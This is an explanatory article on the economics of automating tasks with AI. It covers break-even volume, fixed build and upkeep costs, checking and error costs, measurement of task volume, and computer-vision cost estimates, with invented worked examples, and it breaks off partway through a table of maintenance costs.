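# When Automating a Task Pays: Volume, Fixed Costs, Errors and the Price of AI

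## The calculation behind a decision to automate

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. These machines have included looms, industrial robots and accounting software, and now include AI models that read documents, write text and operate other programs. Economists usually study automation one task at a time. A task is a unit of work that a firm can transfer from a person to a machine, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Deciding whether to automate a task is a fairly ordinary investment problem. The firm pays to set up a system, pays a little more each time it runs, pays people to check the output and bears the cost of some mistakes. In return, it saves the labor that the task used to take. Whether the saving covers the costs depends heavily on volume, the number of times a year that the task comes up.

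### Ability, quality and profit

"A machine can do this task" is an ambiguous sentence. It could mean that a program does the task in a loose sense, such as reading the total off most supplier invoices, or that the program is accurate enough for the accounts department. Even a program that accurate may not be worth having. A firm that receives forty invoices a month spends perhaps four hours of a clerk's time on them, which costs less than almost any software project.

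Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treated these questions separately. They first surveyed 3,778 domain experts on how accurate a system would have to be at particular tasks, then calculated whether reaching that accuracy would pay. For single firms using computer vision, it paid on about 11 percent of the wages at stake.

Most of the widely quoted figures on AI and work measure what economists call exposure, which is whether a technology could do a task or speed it up. They don't measure whether anyone would profit from using it. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counted a task as exposed if access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would cut the time a person needs for it. It estimated that a model alone would let workers do about 15 percent of US tasks significantly faster at the same quality.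 Adding software built on top of the model raised the share to between 47 and 56 percent. The models it considered are long obsolete, so the percentages are out of date. The gap between them still matters because it depends on software that somebody has to write, connect and maintain, and exposure scores leave out the cost of that software. The paper itself warned that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation.

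A measure of exposure can also take economics into account. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to judge 18,797 tasks in 124 countries, and counted a task as exposed only where existing technology could credibly take over a real share of the labor under local conditions. The list of tasks and the available technology are the same everywhere, yet the exposed share ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. In low-income countries, 43.2 percent of the task-country pairs would count as exposed by the American standard but not by the local one. These labels are a language model's judgments, not data from firms, so any single percentage should be treated with caution. But they carry some information, because the country-specific scores predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed industry scores did in 11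 of the 12 countries held out of the estimation.

### The rule in task-based economics

The standard rule for when automation pays is short. A firm gives a task to whichever of worker and machine does it at the lower cost per unit. Later task models trace back to Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, where firms adopt a machine only if wages are high enough. Where labor is cheap, producers keep their workers even though the machine exists. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, wrote the condition as

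R × k(j) ≤ w

where k(j) is the capital in a machine that makes one unit of good j, R is the cost of a unit of capital for one period (interest plus wear), and w is the wage of the worker who would otherwise make that unit.

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, applied the same logic to computers. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. In their model, computers are perfect substitutes for workers on routine tasks, and firms can buy any amount of computing at a market price ρ per unit of routine work. The wage for a unit of routine work therefore settles at ρ and falls as ρ falls. They thought ρ was probably higher than the wage for routine work before the computer era, so firms had no reason to buy computing.

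They also checked an implication of this across 140 American industries. An industry whose work was 10 percentage points more routine than another's in 1960 ranked about 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997. The relationship is statistically solid but accounts for only a tenth of the variation between industries, so other factors may also have influenced who bought computers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, gave ability and profit separate symbols. They put tasks in a line, numbered by i, so that a worker's productivity γ(i) rises along it. Machines are able to do every task up to a point I. For those tasks the firm compares R, the rental price of capital, with W/γ(i), the wage divided by what the worker gets done, and pays the smaller of the two. A clerk who earns $40 an hour and handles ten invoices an hour costs $4 per invoice, and $4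 is the number that the machine has to beat. The two costs are equal at some task Ĩ, so machines end up with the tasks below

I* = min{I, Ĩ}

If I is smaller than Ĩ, engineering limits automation, and a new invention raises output. If Ĩ is smaller, cost limits automation, and a further invention changes neither output nor wages because firms don't use the new machine.

Much of the later literature drops this distinction. In *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2019), firms minimize cost by using capital in every task that a machine can do. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt 2026) makes this a formal assumption. The assumption is reasonable for studying how automation affects wages, but such a model is not evidence of which tasks firms will automate, because it takes that as given.

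None of these formulas depends on how often the task comes up, because the models assume that the cost of machines rises in proportion to output. Nakamura and Zeira's machine makes one unit and wears out within the period, so a firm that wants twice the output buys twice as many machines. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024), in *Tasks at Work*, a review of this literature, likewise assume that producers make capital at a constant marginal cost and use it up in the same period. A firm with ten invoices and a firm with ten million therefore face the same cost per invoice and make the same choice. This simplification is tolerable for equipment that firms rent by the hour, but it fits software badly, because firms spend most of the money before the first invoice arrives and then only cents on each additional one.

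### How a fixed cost brings volume in

Two recent papers on AI include the missing costs. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, start with a business that already has its AI system connected. The business gives a task to AI when computing, including retries, plus human review and correction costs no more than doing the task by hand. If review and correction take as long as the task itself, no fall in the price of computing will help. They add that if a firm must still pay for integration, the discounted savings would have to cover that investment too. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, spread the cost of developing a system over the number of times an organization deploys it, then add operating costs and a cost for risk. They also include a cost for risk when people do the work, covering errors, absence and turnover.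 Both papers are theoretical on this point and don't measure what firms pay.

The calculation can be set out in a few lines. The saving per use is

s = h − (c + r + e)

Here h is the cost of having a person do the task once. The running cost, c, is the cost of each additional use of the system, mainly for inference (running a trained model to get an output). The checking cost, r, is the cost of the human time spent reviewing and correcting that output. The error cost, e, is the chance of a mistake that the worker would not have made, multiplied by the loss it causes.

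Against the saving stands the yearly fixed cost, which the firm bears however little it uses the system:

A = F/L + M

F is the cost of building the system, L its useful life in years and M the yearly upkeep. With V for volume, automation pays when

V × s > A

and the break-even volume is A/s. Some papers call it the minimum viable scale. If s is zero or negative there is no break-even volume, and more work only means more loss.

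Dividing both sides of this condition by V and rearranging gives h > c + r + e + A/V. As in the old rule, the firm compares two unit costs, but the machine's unit cost now includes a share of the fixed cost, A/V, which shrinks as volume grows. If A is zero, volume doesn't affect the decision.

Dividing F by L treats a dollar saved in three years as equal to a dollar spent today. A firm that borrows, or that has other uses for its money, should replace F/L with the level yearly payment that would repay F with interest over the system's life:

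F × d / (1 − (1 + d)^−L)

where d is the yearly discount rate. As d approaches zero, the expression shrinks back to F/L. Discounting always raises A, and it does so most for expensive systems with long lives, whose savings arrive late. It leaves upkeep alone, since the firm pays that as it goes.

### An invented example: supplier invoices

Take a clerk who spends 6 minutes on each supplier invoice at a full cost to the firm of $40 an hour. All the numbers in this example are invented. The human cost h is $4.00. An AI system could do the same work for $0.20 per run. The clerk would still look over each result for 1 minute, which costs $0.67. One invoice in a hundred would go wrong in a way the clerk would have avoided, at a loss of $50 each time, so e is $0.50. The saving per invoice is then

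s = $4.00 − ($0.20 + $0.67 + $0.50) = $2.63

The system costs $60,000 to build, lasts 3 years, and costs $12,000 a year to maintain. Without discounting, the annual fixed cost A is $60,000 / 3 + $12,000 = $32,000. The break-even volume is $32,000 / $2.63, or about 12,200 invoices a year.

That is about 49 invoices a working day. Processing them by hand would take about 1,220 hours a year, or roughly 60 percent of a full-time clerk's time. So a firm that keeps a clerk busy on invoices for half the week would lose money on the system, even though it cuts the cost of an invoice by almost two thirds before fixed costs. A firm with 5,000 invoices a year would lose about $19,000 a year, and one with 50,000 would gain about $100,000. Both could buy the same software, and an exposure score would be the same for both.

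At a 10 percent discount rate, the yearly charge for the build rises from $20,000 to about $24,100, and the break-even point rises to about 13,700 invoices.

The figure for h may be too high. The firm saves $4.00 only if it pays for fewer hours or has equally valuable work for the clerk to do in the freed time. If the clerk stays on the payroll with less to do, the true h is lower and may be close to zero. h also measures the firm's saving, which may differ from society's. Acemoglu and Restrepo pointed out in their 2016 paper that where wages exceed what workers' time is worth elsewhere, firms will automate more than a planner using that lower value would choose.

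### What moves the break-even point

The table shows the effect of changing one item at a time while the others stay at their base values. Results are in invoices per year, rounded to the nearest hundred. The base case is 12,200.

| Item and base value | Break-even if the item halves | Break-even if the item doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's time per invoice, 6 minutes | 50,500 | 4,800 |
| Build cost, $60,000 | 8,400 | 19,700 |
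| Upkeep, $12,000 a year | 9,900 | 16,700 |
| Checking time, 1 minute | 10,800 | 16,300 |
| Error rate, 1 in 100 | 11,100 | 15,000 |
| Running cost, $0.20 | 11,700 | 13,200 |

The cost of the human work, h, affects break-even far more than any other input. The saving s is what remains after subtracting other costs from h, so a given percentage change in h makes a larger percentage change in s. Near the base case, a 1 percent rise in h lowers break-even by about 1.5 percent. A change in the wage has a slightly smaller effect than the same percentage change in the minutes of work, because a higher wage also makes checking more expensive. Break-even is about 5,400 invoices at $80 an hour and about 33,100 at $20. If the running cost and the loss from errors stay the same, the saving disappears below roughly $8.40 an hour, and no volume is large enough to break even. This is Zeira's result again,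 and one plausible reason why the same task can be worth automating in one country and not in another.

The running cost, the part that falls when AI companies cut their prices, hardly matters here. If inference were free, break-even would still be about 11,300 invoices. The price of the model matters little when runs are cheap and the labor they replace is moderately expensive, but it would matter more for a task with long documents or many retries.

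The modest figures for errors and checking in the table are somewhat misleading. Both reduce s, and the smaller s becomes, the more each further cent raises the break-even volume. Doubling the checking time adds about 4,100 invoices to that volume and doubling the error rate adds about 2,800, but doubling both adds 9,700. At a little over 6 extra errors per hundred invoices, s reaches zero.

Doubling the system's life reduces annual fixed costs as much as halving the build cost does. Upkeep is easier to overlook, but even a system that cost nothing to build would need about 4,600 invoices a year to pay for its own maintenance. A firm that has already built the system can't recover the $60,000, so it should keep the system running at any volume above 4,600. A firm with 8,000 invoices a year therefore shouldn't build the system, but should keep using one it already has.

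This calculation assumes that the firm knows where one task ends and the next begins. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, showed that comparing costs task by task can give the wrong answer when AI passes its output directly from one step to another and a person checks only the end of the chain. Checking is then a fixed cost of the whole chain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone must also assign each invoice to an account. The clerk does it in 30 seconds, for $0.33. The machine does it for $0.05, plus $0.10 in expected errors and $0.22 for a 20-second check, for a total of $0.37. Considered alone, the step should stay with the clerk. But if the minute the clerk already spends on the invoice covers checking this step too, the machine's cost drops to $0.15 and the firm should automate the step along with the others.

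Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in records of how people use Anthropic's AI models. The steps that AI performs tend to be adjacent in an occupation's workflow, and AI is more likely to perform a given kind of step in occupations where it also performs the neighboring steps. A language model supplied the order of the steps, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The arithmetic does not depend on this evidence, and it implies that a firm should define the task as everything a single check covers before it assigns a value to r.

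## Measuring how often a task is done

The break-even point of 12,200 invoices a year assumes that one system can handle all of them. If the firm receives 13,000 but the system can't read the 4,000 that are handwritten, it handles only 9,000 and the project loses money. The formula should therefore count only the tasks that one system can do each year without the firm paying to set it up again. Neither business records nor public statistics are organized to give that number.

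### The long tail of work

*Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, 2018) sorts an organization's cases, such as orders or insurance claims, into types. Cases belong to the same type if they are similar and staff can handle them in the same way. Typically, the most frequent 20 percent of types account for 80 percent of the cases. These types are frequent enough to justify conventional automation, which means changing the information systems themselves. The least frequent types are so rare or odd that people handle them ad hoc. The types in between are repetitive but don't come up often enough to justify changing those systems.

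Tasks in this middle range suit robotic process automation (RPA), software that operates existing programs through their screens, clicking and typing as a clerk would. One example in the article is a university that hires hundreds of people a year. Its systems for salaries, pensions, teaching and research are separate, so staff type the same details into each one. An RPA program can do this typing without any changes to the systems.

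RPA is "the poor man's workflow management solution", according to van der Aalst, in *Process Mining and RPA*. It lowers the fixed cost A, and so the volume at which automation starts to pay. But it copes badly with exceptions and with screens whose layout changes, which tends to raise upkeep and error costs. If conventional automation costs A₁ a year and saves s₁ per case, and RPA costs less (A₂) but also saves less (s₂), the conventional system is the better choice only above a volume of

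(A₁ − A₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

Below that volume RPA is better, down to its own break-even point of A₂/s₂, where people take over. (If RPA's break-even point is the higher of the two, it has no middle stretch to serve.)

The 80/20 split is a rule of thumb, and the curve in the 2018 article is a sketch that doesn't plot data. The split also counts cases rather than hours. Another of van der Aalst's rules of thumb is that the rare 20 percent of cases consume 80 percent of an organization's resources. If that is roughly right, a rare case takes 16 times as much work as a common one, and a firm that automated the common four fifths of its cases would save only a fifth of the work.

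### How concentrated real cases are

Process mining is the study of event logs recorded by business software. Each entry in a log gives a case, an activity and a time, so an analyst can reconstruct the sequence of steps in every case. Cases with the same sequence form a variant, and counting the cases in each variant is one way to test whether the work has a long tail of variants that each occur rarely.

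Traffic fines follow relatively few paths, or variants. *Navigating Process Mining* (2024) found 231 variants among 150,370 fines, with a single variant covering 56,482, or about 38 percent. Hospital care varies far more. *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining* (2020) counted 845 variants in the records of 1,050 sepsis patients, so most patients followed a path of their own. The same paper found only 102 variants among 31,509 loan applications at a Dutch financial institution, but *Control-Flow-Based Querying of Process Executions from Partially Ordered Event Data* (2022) listed 5,937 for what appear to be the same applications.

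| Event log | Cases | Variants | Average cases per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic fines | 150,370 | 231 | 651 |
| Traffic fines, another definition of variant | 150,370 | 350 | 430 |
| Loan applications, 10 kinds of activity | 31,509 | 102 | 309 |
| Loan applications, finer division | 31,509 | 5,937 | 5 |
| Sepsis patients | 1,050 | 845 | 1.2 |

The two rows for loans differ by a factor of almost 60 because of how the analysts recorded and grouped the steps. Van der Aalst's *On the Pareto Principle in Process Mining* shows how this happens with a small example. Of 100 cases, 65 follow one sequence of steps, 25 follow another, and the other 10 are split evenly among five variants, each with one extra step that appears nowhere else. Deleting those five steps moves all 10 cases into the largest variant, leaving two variants with 75 and 25 cases.

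Whether to delete them depends on whether they change the work the software must do. If the extra step is a phone call that the software can ignore, the firm has 75 cases of one kind, but if it is a fraud check that changes everything after it, the firm has only 65. The number of variants is therefore a poor guide to the number of systems a firm would need. One program may handle hundreds of sequences, while a single step labeled "review document" may cover work that no single program can do.

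Van der Aalst distinguished how often a behavior occurs from whether anyone wants it. Rework and data-entry errors, for example, can be common but unwanted. A firm that corrects 12,000 badly completed forms a year has enough volume to automate the corrections, but it might do better to redesign the form.

Figures showing how concentrated back-office work is are rare, but some exist for the phone company O2. Everest Group's *Practitioner Perspectives* (2015), an interview with the manager who brought in RPA there, reports that O2 handled about 1.2 million transactions a month through more than 400 processes. Lacity and Willcocks (2016) report that at what is evidently the same company, 15 core processes, with more than 160 software robots, accounted for 35 percent of back-office work. So fewer than 4 percent of the processes made up over a third of the work, though the two sources may define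 a process differently.

### Counting unlike cases as one task

The most serious mistake in counting how often a task is done is to add up cases that share a name but need different systems. Many studies of automation take their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which describes 18,796 tasks in 1,016 occupations. One of these tasks is operating "radiographic or ultrasound equipment" and interpreting the images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) found such descriptions too broad and split them, separating operating the machine from reading the image. They noted that even then, a system that reads x-rays for broken bones may not be able to read ultrasounds for cancer.

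Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that most radiology models looked for a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60 percent of the models were for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which accounted for only a minority of the scans. Developers focused on these diseases partly because training a model takes many annotated examples, and rare scans supply few.

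The formula from the previous section can be extended to deal with this. Let A₀ be the yearly fixed cost that all types of case share, a the extra yearly fixed cost of covering one more type, and vᵢ the volume of type i. Adding type i pays when

vᵢ × s > a

and the whole system pays when the sum of (vᵢ × s − a), taken over the types worth adding, exceeds A₀. If a is close to zero, only total volume matters and lumping the types together does no harm. If a is large, total volume says very little.

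Li and colleagues addressed the same difficulty from the cost side by estimating how many separate visual judgments each O*NET task contains. They estimated about 20 for a light-truck driver's inspection of the vehicle, such as whether the oil level is adequate and whether there is enough washer fluid. The volume is still one inspection, but the system has to be able to make 20 judgments.

### Small batches in a factory

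Factories that make many products in small quantities also face this problem. A robot arm can weld or load thousands of different parts, but each new part needs a program and perhaps a new gripper or fixture. The factory pays this fixed cost for each new part, however few copies it makes.

Suppose a robot costs $30,000 a year, plus $600 a year in programming and fixtures for each product it handles, and saves $1.50 per piece (these numbers are invented). Programming the robot for another product then saves money if the factory makes more than 400 pieces of that product a year. The table compares three factories that each make 50,000 pieces.

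| Product mix | Products worth programming | Yearly result of buying the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 product | 1 | gain of $44,400 |
| 10 products of 3,000 pieces, 200 products of 100 pieces | 10 | gain of $9,000 |
| 250 products of 200 pieces | 0 | loss of $30,000 |

Total output is identical in all three. The second factory gains because it leaves 20,000 pieces in human hands.

A firm needs to know its batch sizes as well as its annual output per product, because someone must change the fixture and load the program each time production switches to another product. If the second factory makes its ten main products in batches of 50, it has 600 changeovers a year. If each costs $20 more than it would in manual production, they add $12,000 a year and turn the gain of $9,000 into a loss of $3,000. Batches of 200 would cut the changeovers to 150 and their added cost to $3,000, leaving a gain of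 $6,000.

### Estimating volume without a count

Much of the work that suits RPA leaves no usable log because people do it by copying things between systems. Firms usually find such work through interviews and observation, which can miss routines that workers perform without noticing, as *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) pointed out. Recording people's screens catches more, but the recordings mix several routines together and have no case numbers, so software must first work out where one execution ends and the next begins. *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (2025) proposed a technique for this and warned that methods sensitive to stray actions produce faulty logs.

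Economists who study thousands of firms have no logs at all, and they usually estimate a wage bill instead of a count. Volume times the human cost per use, V × h, is what a firm spends on having people do the task. Call it B. The condition V × s > A then becomes

B × s/h > A

In the invoice example, s/h is about 0.66, so the system breaks even when the firm spends about $48,700 a year processing invoices by hand. If running, checking and error costs are small compared with h, then s/h is close to 1 and B is nearly all the firm needs to know to decide. If those costs are large, automation can pay for one task but not for another with the same wage bill.

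Svanberg and colleagues calculated B by multiplying a worker's yearly pay, the task's share of the job, and the number of such workers in the firm. In their example, a bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each. Checking ingredients makes up about 6 percent of a baker's duties, so automating it could save about $14,000 a year, far less than a computer vision system costs.

Public data don't show how many bakers a given firm employs, so the calculation spreads occupations across firms according to averages and misses firms that specialize. Svanberg and colleagues found that in the extreme case where every firm employs a single occupation, the value of a task would rise at most tenfold.

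A task's share of the job is the weakest input. O*NET doesn't report how long tasks take, so both Svanberg and colleagues and Li and colleagues weighted tasks by how important workers rate them on a five-point scale. This compresses the differences between tasks, because the most important task can count for at most five times as much as the least important. An average occupation has about 18.5 tasks, so a typical task gets about 5 percent of the job almost regardless of what it is. The bakery's 6 percent is close to that figure, so it seems to be weak evidence of how much time the task takes.

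O*NET also asks workers how often they perform each task, with seven possible answers from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". It publishes the percentage choosing each answer, as Demirer and colleagues noted, so any single figure for a task's frequency depends on how the researcher summarizes the answers. The top answer also has no upper limit. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) converted it to seven times a day, but a clerk who spends 6 minutes on each invoice could process 70 in seven hours. For high-volume work, which matters most here, an estimate based on the survey can be too low by a factor of ten.

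Frequency isn't time, either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the missing durations by having a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer each time, then solving for durations that respect the ranking and fill a seven-hour day. Ranking tasks by frequency alone matched their time shares to a statistically significant degree in only 131 of 876 occupations. Importance did better, with 504. The effect on single occupations can be large:

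| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed to AI | Estimated share of working time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

These time shares are estimates too. In 64 percent of occupations no solution fitted the whole ranking, so the method had to drop part of it. Workers in five occupations ranked durations in broadly the same order as the model, but only 10 or 11 people took part per occupation.

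*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) took the seemingly simpler approach of asking workers for their hours, and reported average weekly hours among the people who perform each activity. Multiplying such an average by everyone in the occupation would overstate the total, because it would count people who don't perform the activity. Li and colleagues asked about both frequency and share of working time. The frequencies ranged from less than once a year to more than 3,000 times a day, which is a good reason to ask, though their main estimates still relied on importance scores.

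### When cheaper work becomes more frequent

All of these methods measure volume at the present cost. If a task gets cheaper, people may do it more often, and a system that looked too expensive at the old volume may then pay for itself.

Medical imaging is a well-documented case. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read more scans. At Vancouver General Hospital, productivity rose 27 percent for plain x-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year, according to Works in Progress. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and doctors ordered more scans per visit. Scanners also improved in those years, so faster reading can't explain the whole increase. A rise in volume also doesn't always mean more work. With 60 percent more scans, total reading time would rise by about a quarter at the x-ray productivity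 gain and fall by about a fifth at the CT gain.

Some tasks were not done at all until AI reduced the effort they required. In *The boring case for AI*, an economist's account of using an AI coding tool for small jobs, Backman describes building an interactive website to accompany a research paper. The technology had existed for years, but building the site hadn't been worth the effort. This is one person's experience, but it suggests there is work that surveys of existing tasks cannot count.

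Extra uses are worth less on average than the original ones, because if they had been worth the full human cost, the firm would already have been paying people to do them. Suppose a firm checks 10,000 deliveries a year against its orders, at the same costs as in the invoice example. Automating those checks would save $26,300, which is $5,700 less than the fixed cost of $32,000. But each further check would cost $1.37 instead of $4.00, so the firm would also check 6,000 smaller deliveries. If the value of these extra checks is spread evenly between $1.37 and $4.00, each is worth an average of about $1.32 more than it costs. Together they would add about $7,900, leaving the firm with a profit of about $2,200. Valuing them at the full saving of $2.63 each would put the profit at about $10,100, more than four times too high.

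## Estimating the cost of building a system

A firm that knows its volume still has to estimate A, the yearly fixed cost. The invoice example assumed that a system costs $60,000 to build and $12,000 a year to maintain. Real figures are scarce because companies seldom publish what they spend. The most detailed estimates are for computer vision, software that recognizes what is in an image, such as a cracked part or a broken bone in an x-ray.

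### What the money buys

Engineers design the system, write the code around the AI model and connect it to the firm's cameras, databases and other programs. Someone also has to collect examples of the task and label them with the right answers. Developers usually use these examples to fine-tune a general-purpose model, meaning that they further train a model that someone else has already trained on broad data. They rarely train one from scratch.

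The last-mile cost of a general technology is the cost of fitting it to one firm's data, software and rules. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that AI can't spread from a few general systems to the many specialized ones businesses need without a lot of this expensive customization.

Firms also pay to find out whether a project is worth doing. As Borge (2022) observed, the business case for AI usually comes from a pilot, and pilots can be slow and expensive. Some pilots fail, and firms have to recover the cost of those from the systems that succeed. If a pilot costs $40,000 and one in four leads to a working system (invented numbers), a firm spends $160,000 on pilots for each working system.

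Upkeep of an AI model includes retraining as well as the repairs that any software needs. A model's accuracy tends to drop when conditions stop resembling its training data, a problem engineers call drift. *Planning for AI Sustainment* (Cruickshank and Kohtz, 2024) discusses army software that spots vehicles from the ground. It may fail when the unit moves from the countryside to a city or when someone installs a different sensor, though neither change would trouble a human observer much. Some models need retraining once a year and others every day, particularly where people are trying to fool them.

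### From required accuracy to the cost of data

In January 2024, Svanberg and colleagues published what they called the first estimate of which tasks are both technically feasible and economically attractive to automate. To find tasks that computer vision might do, they picked 190 relevant work activities from O*NET, manually reviewed the 1,922 task descriptions attached to them, and kept 420. Of these, 414 occur in American businesses outside farming. They left out work whose standards change every time, such as checking how costumes look on stage, and work with a cheaper fix, such as reading a gauge that could send its readings directly to a computer.

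They then surveyed people familiar with each job, mainly asking how high a worker's error rate could be before someone else would get the work. They collected an average of nine answers per task. For 33 tasks they found nobody who knew the occupation, so they used the average for the other tasks, an accuracy of 92 percent. Respondents also reported whether images of the work and records of the right answers already existed, and how expensive they would be to create. Svanberg and colleagues converted these replies into a price per labeled image, from $0 to $31.25.

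The link between accuracy and the amount of data comes from Thompson, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems*. They fitted an equation to 48 results from published experiments and 8 from projects at IBM's clients. For a fine-tuned model that sorts images into categories, it reduces to a power law:

error rate = k × D^−0.123

D is the number of labeled images, and k is larger when the model has to tell more categories apart. Because the exponent is small, improving accuracy is very expensive. To halve the error rate, a developer needs 2^(1/0.123), or about 280, times as many labeled images.

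The table applies the equation to a task with two equally common categories, such as "sound" and "defective", for which k is about 0.18. It assumes each image costs one cent, as Svanberg and colleagues did when both the image and its label are missing but very cheap to get.

| Required accuracy | Labeled images needed | Cost at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 640 | $6 |
| 95% | 29,000 | $290 |
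| 96% | 179,000 | $1,800 |
| 98% | 50 million | $500,000 |
| 99% | 14 billion | $140 million |

Data costs almost nothing when a task needs only low accuracy, but too much to justify automation when it needs high accuracy. The difference between the two is only a few percentage points, which is a problem because survey respondents probably can't tell a 2 percent error rate from a 4 percent one in their own work.

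Computing power for training adds much less to the cost. With the prices and model size that Svanberg and colleagues used, their formula gives $1.20 per million images. That may be too low, since image models of this type use each parameter many times per image, but even a hundred times as much would be small compared with the cost of labeling.

### The five-year cost

Svanberg and colleagues added up the cost of a system over five years, the service life that US national accounts assume for custom software. In simplified notation, the total is

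E + D + T + Σ [ (M + K × D) / (1 + d)^t + (G + K × T) / ((1 + d)(1 + m))^t ]

with the sum running over years t = 0 to 4. E is the engineering cost of building the system, D now stands for the cost of the data, and T is the cost of computing for training. M is the yearly engineering upkeep, G the yearly computing cost of using the system, and K the number of times a year that the firm retrains it, which is one in the main case. Each retraining costs about as much in data and computing as the first training did. The discount rate d is 5 percent, and computing gets cheaper by a rate m of 22 percent a year. On the other side of the comparison is five years of wages and benefits for the workers' time on the task, discounted in the same way.

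The study used the same engineering costs for all 414 tasks, $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Both figures come from a single IBM project that forecast demand from time series and did not involve images.

Six IBM engineers worked full time on the build for six months, at $40,000 a month each. Four of the client's engineers, at $16,666 a month each, spent 80 percent of their time on it, and one subject expert spent 5 percent. The IBM engineers account for more than four fifths of the build's cost. At the client's own rate for engineers, the same six people would have cost $600,000 instead of $1.44 million, and the whole build about $925,000. The four client engineers each spend 30 percent of their time maintaining the system.

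Five years of upkeep costs about $1.10 million after discounting, which brings the engineering total to $2.87 million. This is equivalent to about $631,000 a year for five years, not including data or computing.

This is why a vision system would not be worth the cost for the small bakery discussed earlier, with about $14,000 a year at stake. Including benefits, each baker's ingredient checks cost the firm roughly $4,200 a year, so a bakery would need about 150 bakers to cover the engineering cost alone. An industrial bakery might have that many.

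### Which firms could recover the cost

By this calculation, most vision work would not be worth automating for individual American firms. About 36 percent of jobs include at least one task exposed to computer vision, but only 8 percent include one that would be worth automating. Vision tasks take up a small part of most jobs and account for 1.6 percent of all pay. The tasks worth automating account for about 0.4 percent of all pay, or 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks when calculated from unrounded figures.

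The share of vision work worth automating depends heavily on firm size. The median employee works in a firm where almost none of it is. A firm with 5,000 employees is larger than 99.9 percent of American firms but could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision labor. Even a firm as large as Walmart, with 1.6 million US employees, would leave 15 percent of its vision labor to people. If a single system could serve the whole country, the share worth automating would be 88 percent instead of 23 percent, so the main obstacle is that the work is divided among so many employers.

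Svanberg and colleagues also found that costs must fall exponentially for the automated share to grow linearly. Some tasks take only a few minutes of a low-paid worker's day in a small firm, so even a $1,000 system would lose money on them. Others involve so much labor that a system costing over $100 million could pay for itself. The wage bills for single tasks span this whole range, and each tenfold step contains a roughly similar share of exposed pay, so each tenfold cut in cost makes about the same additional share worth automating.

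In one of the study's tests, which assumed that an AI system was worth twice as much as the worker it replaced, the share of exposed pay worth automating rose from 23 percent to 30. Doubling a system's value affects the decision in the same way as halving all its costs, so halving costs would also add about 7 percentage points. If each further halving added the same amount, costs would have to fall roughly fifteenfold before half of the exposed pay was worth automating.

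### How far the result moves

Svanberg and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time. They cut engineering costs to a fifth and doubled them, halved and doubled the price of data, and assumed systems would last from two to ten years. They also tried different computing prices, retraining schedules and levels of required accuracy. No single change raised the share worth automating above 33 percent.

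They then tried a "bare-bones" case, in which data and computing are free and a small team does all the engineering. Two engineers spend 80 percent of their time on the system for six months, and 30 percent from then on. With a little of an expert's time, this costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. The five-year present value at 5 percent is

$165,000 + $122,840 × (1 + 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + 1/1.05³ + 1/1.05⁴) ≈ $723,000

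| Case | Engineering cost over five years | Share of exposed pay worth automating |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | $2.87 million | 23% |
| AI worth twice as much as the worker | $2.87 million | 30% |
| Engineering at a fifth of the cost | $0.57 million | at most 33% |
| Bare-bones | $0.72 million | 49% |

In the last two rows, engineering costs more in the bare-bones case than in the case that cuts it to a fifth, yet the share worth automating is at least 16 points higher. The difference must come from making data and computing free, and computing is already cheap in this model. The cost of data therefore rules out a large share of automation in the main estimate. That cost depends on the power law and on survey answers that the researchers had to convert into dollars.

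In their one comparison with actual labor markets, their measures of vision exposure and economic attractiveness together explained 10.9 percent of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, months and states from 2010 to 2020. The best of the older automation measures explained 10.7 percent. This is mildly encouraging, but it can't confirm the cost estimates, because many things besides the cost of vision software affect who loses a job.

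### Whether $720,000 is a sensible minimum

The bare-bones system costs $720,000, which is a lot of money for most firms. That is about $159,000 a year, so our bakery would need about 38 bakers to break even. The true minimum may be lower, because over three quarters of the total is upkeep, and upkeep is that high only if two engineers earning $200,000 a year each permanently spend almost a third of their time on one system.

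Cruickshank and Kohtz provide a separate estimate of upkeep. They priced the work of maintaining one model that recognizes targets for an army brigade, using typical contractor rates at the unit's home station:

| Maintenance task | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | 32 | $60 | $1,920 |
| Collecting and labeling data | 120 | $40 | $4,800 |
| Monitoring the data | 80 | $60 | $4,800 |
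| Monitoring the model | 80 | $60 | $4,800 |
| Yearly renewal and certification | 180 | $120 | $21,600 |

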